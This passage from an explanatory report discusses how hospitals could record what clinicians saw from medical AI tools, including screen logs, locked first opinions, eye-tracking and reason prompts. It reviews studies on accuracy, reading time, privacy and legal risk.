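MedLog's outputs field contains what clinicians were meant to see, so a hospital would need another record to show what they actually saw. It could save screenshots or a screen recording, or it could save the image, the overlay and a list of when each appeared, moved or disappeared.

The exact timing matters because some clinicians start before the AI has finished. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) measured how often radiologists had already opened a scan when software alerted them to a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In those cases, the reading began without AI, even though the final record would contain both the alert and the diagnosis.

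Saving the output is especially important for language models, because a reviewer who runs the model again may get different advice from what the doctor received. In the San Diego pilot, repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average. But when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, the model gave conflicting answers for 36.6% of patients.

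A screen recording takes up much more space than a list of events. One uncompressed picture of a 2560 × 1440 screen takes about 11 megabytes, so saving one per second during the 69-second reading in the invented case would take about 760 megabytes. Compression would reduce this greatly. A list of when the box appeared and disappeared would take less than a kilobyte, but the hospital would also need to keep the original image and the software that displayed it to reconstruct what was on the screen.

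The list also protects privacy better than a recording of the whole screen, which could include other patients' names, private messages and every pause in the clinician's work. The list can be limited to the AI result, but it might miss a display fault, such as a box drawn in the wrong place. A hospital could also take an occasional screenshot of the image window to check for this.

There appears to be no published trial of full display capture in routine care. Even a perfect system would only establish exposure.

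### Locking in a first opinion

During sequential reading, the software can save and lock the clinician's unaided conclusion before showing the AI output. The clinician can then give a different final opinion.

Suppose the radiologist in the invented case had worked this way and signed the same report, which included the nodule on the right but not the collapsed lung on the left. The stored first opinion could have been any of these:

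| First opinion | Change after seeing the box | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | None | The box did not change the report |
| Nothing abnormal | Added the nodule | The box led to the nodule, but the radiologist had already missed the collapse |
| Collapsed lung | Added the nodule and removed the collapse | The box led to the nodule and may have led the radiologist to dismiss the collapse |

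The signed report would be identical in all three versions, but the pair of opinions distinguishes them.

A clinician's second opinion can also differ from the first because they have looked at the case twice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) makes this point about one part of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists reviewed the same 50 cases again with AI. A hospital could estimate the effect of the second look by sometimes asking clinicians to review a case again without showing them any AI output.

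Sequential reading also changes the influence it is meant to record. A box visible from the start can lead a radiologist to stop searching early, which can't happen when the box appears only after the search. A hospital that switched to sequential reading would therefore learn little about how its earlier, concurrent system had affected radiologists.

### Does a first opinion improve accuracy?

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after giving a provisional opinion. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%.

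Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% in the other group. The difference was clearer near the 60% threshold. The first group was 24 percentage points more likely to report findings just above the threshold than those just below it, while the second group was 11 points more likely. The second group made nearly all its decisions before seeing any flags, so most of its 11-point increase probably came from differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the two increases is therefore a better estimate of the flags' effect than the first group's 24 points.

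Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 91% when radiologists had AI from the start and 90% when they gave a first opinion. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. Radiologists who gave a first opinion were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%), but the groups were too small to establish either difference with confidence.

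*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first ended with 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

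The saved first opinions showed how much the second group had changed. They had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

The physicians also pasted their first answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyze the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers still affected its output. To keep the two opinions separate, a hospital would need to hide the physician's locked opinion from the AI.

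The review *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* found that radiologists' sensitivity for lung nodules on CT was about 2 percentage points higher when they read the scan first and used AI afterwards than when they used AI while reading. Only two of its studies compared the two methods. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, reports that several studies found using AI while reading faster but slightly less accurate.

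### How much time it takes

Clinicians in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray whether or not they gave an opinion before seeing the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who gave their opinion first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's first. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

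The added time could be proportionally larger for quick, routine images. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists through 18,680 chest radiographs, with AI results available for two months and hidden for another two. Readings averaged 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without. If radiologists spent 14.8 seconds reading each radiograph unaided and then 5 seconds on the AI result, 100 radiographs would take 33 minutes, compared with 22 when AI results were available from the start.

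AI saved time on images where it found no abnormality, cutting reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Other images took about the same time with or without AI. An unaided first reading would lose this saving, but it would preserve the radiologist's full attention on images where the absence of a mark might be falsely reassuring. A hospital could lose less time by asking for an unaided first opinion on only a random sample of images.

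### Careless or stubborn first opinions

Radiologists may read less carefully when they expect AI support, as the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier suggests. A careless first opinion would make the AI appear more helpful than it was. Hospitals could check whether first opinions become less accurate, and could withhold the AI's output in some randomly chosen cases so that the first opinion would be final.

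The opposite problem is that clinicians may stick to what they have already written. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI output, or 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. Yet the AI was more accurate than they were, at 94%.

Pathologists seem to have been more willing to change their answers in *iSight* (2026), which tested an AI that assesses stained tissue. In one collection of images, they switched to the AI's answer in 34.3% of disagreements about the stain's location, 28.0% of those about its intensity and 21.3% of those about its amount. The difference between the two studies may come partly from how they recorded answers. Fogliato and colleagues' form started with every finding set to "no", so a locked "no" could mean that the radiologist had rejected a finding or had never considered it. A hospital that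 wanted meaningful first opinions would need to avoid such defaults, which would mean more clicking.

Reluctance to change can be harmful, but it also protects clinicians from wrong advice. The stored pairs would let a hospital check how often each kind of change, or refusal to change, turned out to be right.

Sequential reading does not work on live video. An endoscopist would have to examine the bowel once without the AI's boxes and again with them. This would lengthen the procedure, and the second view would not match the first. A surgeon cannot make a cut without guidance and then repeat it with guidance.

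### Recording gaze

Gaze is one of the few other sources of evidence during live procedures. In *Impact of Reviewing Procedure With Visual Gaze Patterns*, researchers attached an eye tracker to an endoscopy monitor during real operations to remove growths from the lining of the digestive tract. The tracker recorded where the operator looked every 30 milliseconds, in sync with the video. A similar recording made while an AI draws boxes around polyps could show whether the endoscopist looked at a polyp before or after its box appeared.

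Eye trackers also work in reading rooms, though they miss some of the gaze data. In the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, 77% to 100% of each radiologist's readings in a session had usable gaze data. A reading counted as usable if the tracker captured more than half of the gaze samples, so even a usable record could have large gaps. The radiologists had to look at 16 points on the screen before every session to calibrate the tracker.

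Other studies suggest that longer use of eye trackers could be tiring. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* put a tracker in a radiologist's normal workspace but limited each session to 30 images, partly to avoid fatigue. Radiologists in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* said they tired faster than usual because they could not move freely. They also used a single screen, while radiologists usually use several.

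Eye-tracking glasses allow more movement. In one experiment in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, the glasses produced usable data for 18 of 19 radiologists, though the researchers sometimes had to recalibrate the glasses between cases. They also recorded sound and a video of whatever was in front of the wearer, which in a hospital could include patients and colleagues.

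The recordings need little storage. At 60 samples per second, the 69-second reading in the invented case would produce 4,140 samples, or about 50 kilobytes.

Staff privacy is harder to protect, because gaze data can reveal more than where someone looked. *Take a break*, a study of whether breast screening readers should have enforced breaks, used three cameras mounted on monitors at NHS screening centres to record blinking. A hospital with similar equipment might use it to look for signs of tiredness in individual readers. The hospital could reduce this risk by storing only whether the gaze entered the marked area and for how long, then deleting the raw recording. But this would also delete evidence about the unmarked areas, including the left lung in the invented case.

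Patients' consent also needs attention. Because the endoscopy researchers studied existing recordings, they did not obtain individual written consent. They posted their plan on the hospital's website and excluded patients who did not want to take part.

### Asking for a reason

The system could prompt clinicians at the moment of decision to record whether the AI output changed their mind and why. Hindsight bias would not affect their answers, but clinicians can only report influences they are aware of.

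The tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City shows how this might work. A clinician judged whether alerts reflected worsening disease, recovery, a hospital infection or nothing identifiable, and added comments to 1,105 of the 3,406 records. For one patient, the clinician dismissed or was unsure about five alerts that came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe stage, and the log kept a record of those doubts.

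The pilot is weak evidence that busy clinicians would answer such prompts, because the person who received the alerts had joined the study to assess them and was not involved in the patients' care. The analysis also covered only responses from 06:00 to 16:00, when study clinicians were available. The reasons given could not show influence on treatment, since the doctors treating the patients did not know about the alerts.

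A prompt that took five seconds would add about a third to the time needed to read a routine chest radiograph. A hospital could instead lock the clinician's first opinion and ask for a reason only when the clinician changed it. Fogliato and colleagues' eight radiologists made 70 changes in 320 readings, so they would have seen fewer than one prompt per four images. This would keep the workload down, but it would not record why clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their first opinion. To collect those reasons, the hospital could also ask about a random sample of such cases.

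### When records count against clinicians

Detailed records would give managers new ways to judge individual staff. A hospital might compare how often each radiologist rejects AI marks, or reprimand a nurse for ignoring alerts, without considering how many of them were wrong. Noori and colleagues note that clinicians may see logging as a threat to their professional autonomy. They recommend presenting it as a way to learn and giving clinicians strong representation on the bodies that govern the records. A hospital could also let its quality team see only totals and require separate approval to open an individual's record.

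Once a hospital sets targets based on a log, people may pursue them in ways that harm patients. Noori and colleagues warn that staff or developers could reduce the number of recorded problems by changing what they document. Radiologists whose managers monitor how often they disagree with the AI might accept its doubtful marks to keep that number down. The proposed remedy is to decide in advance how the hospital will analyse the log and who will answer for the results, but this will not help if the hospital chooses a poor measure.

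Radiologists who expect lawyers to read their first opinions might also write them defensively, saying that nothing can be excluded, which would make it hard to tell whether the AI had changed anything. Asking for a probability for each finding would make evasion more obvious, but a radiologist could still enter 50% for every difficult case.

The mock jurors were more lenient after two readings, which suggests that a stored first opinion could sometimes protect the radiologist in court. But in the third version of the invented case, it would show that the radiologist had found the collapsed lung and then removed it from the report. The patient could use both opinions as evidence of negligence, though they would also be the radiologist's best evidence that the box had contributed to the mistake. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping MedLog's records outside the legal medical record, but that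 alone would not prevent a court from ordering the hospital to disclose them.
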